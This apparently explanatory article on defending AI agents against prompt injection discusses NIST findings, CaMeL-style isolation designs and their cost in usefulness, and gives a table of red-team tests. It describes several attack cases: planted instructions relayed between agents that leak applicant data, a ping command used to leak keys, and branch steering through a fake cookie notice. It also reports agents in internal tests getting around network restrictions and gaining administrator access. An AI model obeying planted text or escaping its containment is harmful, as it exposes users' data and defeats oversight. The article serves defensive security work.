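In June 2026 NIST presented this proof as a reason to replace "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. According to Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences*, NIST's recommended approach includes ongoing red teaming, and NIST still thinks developers can make systems harder to attack. How to do the monitoring is less clear. In a March report on AI systems already in use, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

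Neither proof shows how long an attacker would need to find a working prompt, or how much harm the prompt would do. The proofs are good reasons not to promise perfect safety, but they don't show that defence is futile.

Organisations that deal with prompt injection in practice are also pessimistic about eliminating it. OpenAI compares it to online scams and thinks it is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that removing it completely may be impossible, according to a public comment by the think tank FDD (2026).

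### What defenders have that attackers lack

A developer can attack its own model before release, with access that outsiders don't have. OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of attackers by using its knowledge of its models' internals and defences and its large supply of computing power. The company hides its models' full reasoning from users, so an outsider may learn only that an attack failed. OpenAI's automated attacker can use that reasoning to determine how close the attack came and why it failed.

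Developers can also see attacks across many customers. OpenAI says it can reproduce a technique it observes in real use in its own tests and improve the defences for everyone. An attacker who uses a new method widely therefore risks having it blocked.

These advantages are real, but OpenAI's account of them includes one demonstration and no count of how often its red team finds an attack before outsiders do. That count would be the most direct evidence of whether the company is ahead. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI made repairs, though the Institute had some of the same privileged access as OpenAI.

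The company with the email assistant has fewer advantages because it can't inspect or retrain its supplier's model. But it controls which files the assistant can open and where it can send them, and those limits still apply after an attacker has fooled the model.

### Planning for a hijacked model

Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to become much less of a problem without disappearing, as buffer overflows did. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold, and an attacker can use the excess to run commands. These attacks were a serious problem in the early 2000s, but better design and several layers of defence have since greatly reduced the problem.

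One important defence was to separate data from commands. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) explains that an operating system can mark an area of memory for writing data or for running code, but not both. Language models have no equivalent, and the researchers suspect that persistent attackers will always get past models trained to tell data from commands. They recommend treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the limits outside it, as an operating system does with an unknown program.

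Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a design of this kind, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted content. It writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. A second model reads emails and other untrusted text. It has no tools and can only return information, such as a name or a summary.
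3. The interpreter runs the plan and labels each piece of information with its source and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks those labels against security rules.

If an employee asks the email assistant to summarise new mail, the plan contains no step for sending files. A stranger's message can corrupt the summary, but it can't add one. Under this guarantee, called control-flow integrity, untrusted text may determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes but can't create a new branch.

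The security rules matter when the plan does include sending something. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send each customer the document they requested. A stranger could request the customer list, and the plan would have a step for sending it. A rule that only staff may receive that file would stop the attack.

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user's request, the developer's instructions and the output of some tools can be trusted (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). CaMeL therefore does little against jailbreaks, which come from the user. To counter those, developers still have to rely on refusals, filters and making attacks harder to carry out.

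### The cost in usefulness

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes agents with CaMeL as performing about as well on ordinary tasks as unprotected agents, but a later test found that agents did substantially worse with CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

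Most failures occurred because the agent committed to a plan too early. Sometimes the need for an extra step became clear only after a tool returned its results. In other cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and supplied data for nearby dates instead, and the next agent continued without noticing.

Planning is harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planning model has to prepare for pop-ups, missing buttons and other surprises without seeing them. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The resulting plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four in a simpler office test.

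Foerster and colleagues report that their protected agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently the ones that an unprotected Claude agent had completed. The protected agent completed 62 of them within five tries, but only 31 on the first, and a user would need a way to tell which try had worked. It needed only about 1.9 times as much text processing as an unprotected agent.

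Good security rules are also hard to write. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs because the app does a fixed set of jobs, but an agent's job changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that having another language model write the rules would again make the protection depend on an unreliable component. If a model combines a trusted file with a stranger's email, the cautious choice is to treat the whole result as untrusted, but rules that do this may soon block most useful work.

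### Testing the assumptions

With a design like CaMeL, the red team spends less time looking for words that fool the model and more time checking whether the assumptions behind its guarantee hold.

Peters-Gill and colleagues combined three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and broke the assumption that the request an agent receives can be trusted. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The first agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent trusted everything in that request, so it followed the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

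The researchers fixed this by making agents pass untrusted information separately from instructions. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never with the fix. But the attacks came from a fixed collection that never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so this result is weaker evidence for the fix than the logic of its design. The interpreter also has a known fault that can make it label information as trusted even when untrusted text determined its value.

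The next table turns such weaknesses into tests for the email assistant.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The planning model sees only trusted text | One agent includes a stranger's words in its request to another | Send a planted message through the calendar agent |
| Labels stay accurate | Untrusted text determines a value that the interpreter labels as trusted | Let an email settle a yes-or-no choice and inspect the label on the result |
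| The rules cover every way out | A permitted command also sends data | Try to leak the list through links, calendar events and network requests |
| Every branch of the plan is safe | False information leads the agent down the wrong branch | Send a false notice that an auditor has changed address |
| People check what they approve | An employee clicks without reading | Put a few wrong recipients among ordinary requests |

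Real attacks have exploited gaps like the third one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. A hidden instruction made Claude Code use ping to leak secret keys. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 real attacks on agents and concluded that all of them involved information flowing somewhere it shouldn't have.

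Foerster and colleagues demonstrated the fourth kind of failure, which they call branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included a step for dismissing such notices. They tried checking the page's code and consulting a second model, but found attacks that got past each defence. Similarly, when defences against buffer overflows stopped attackers from running their own code, some learned to misuse code that was already in the program.

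The surrounding software can fail even without an outside attacker. During internal tests at OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off, agents used a shared service for downloading software to get around their network restrictions. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Christodorescu and colleagues blame incomplete isolation and don't think the incident shows that containment is hopeless. Their reading is fair, but the incident also shows how hard it is to find every way out before a capable agent does.

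A red team can check some plans before the agent acts. Nikolaou and colleagues' system turns each plan into a map of possible steps and tests it against rules that cover the whole task. For the email assistant, one rule might be

Always(sent(file) ⇒ approved(file))

meaning that the assistant never sends a file without approval. If any path through the plan breaks the rule, the system shows that path to the planning model and asks for a new plan. It may reject some safe plans because it simplifies repeated steps, and it can't detect a harm that nobody has written a rule against.

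The team can also assume that an attacker has already fooled the model that reads the mail. It could replace that model with a simple program that always returns what an attacker would want, such as a false address or a request for the customer list. If the list still can't get out, a cleverer email shouldn't change the result. The test stays valid when the supplier changes the model, but the team needs to repeat it whenever the tools, the rules or the interpreter change.
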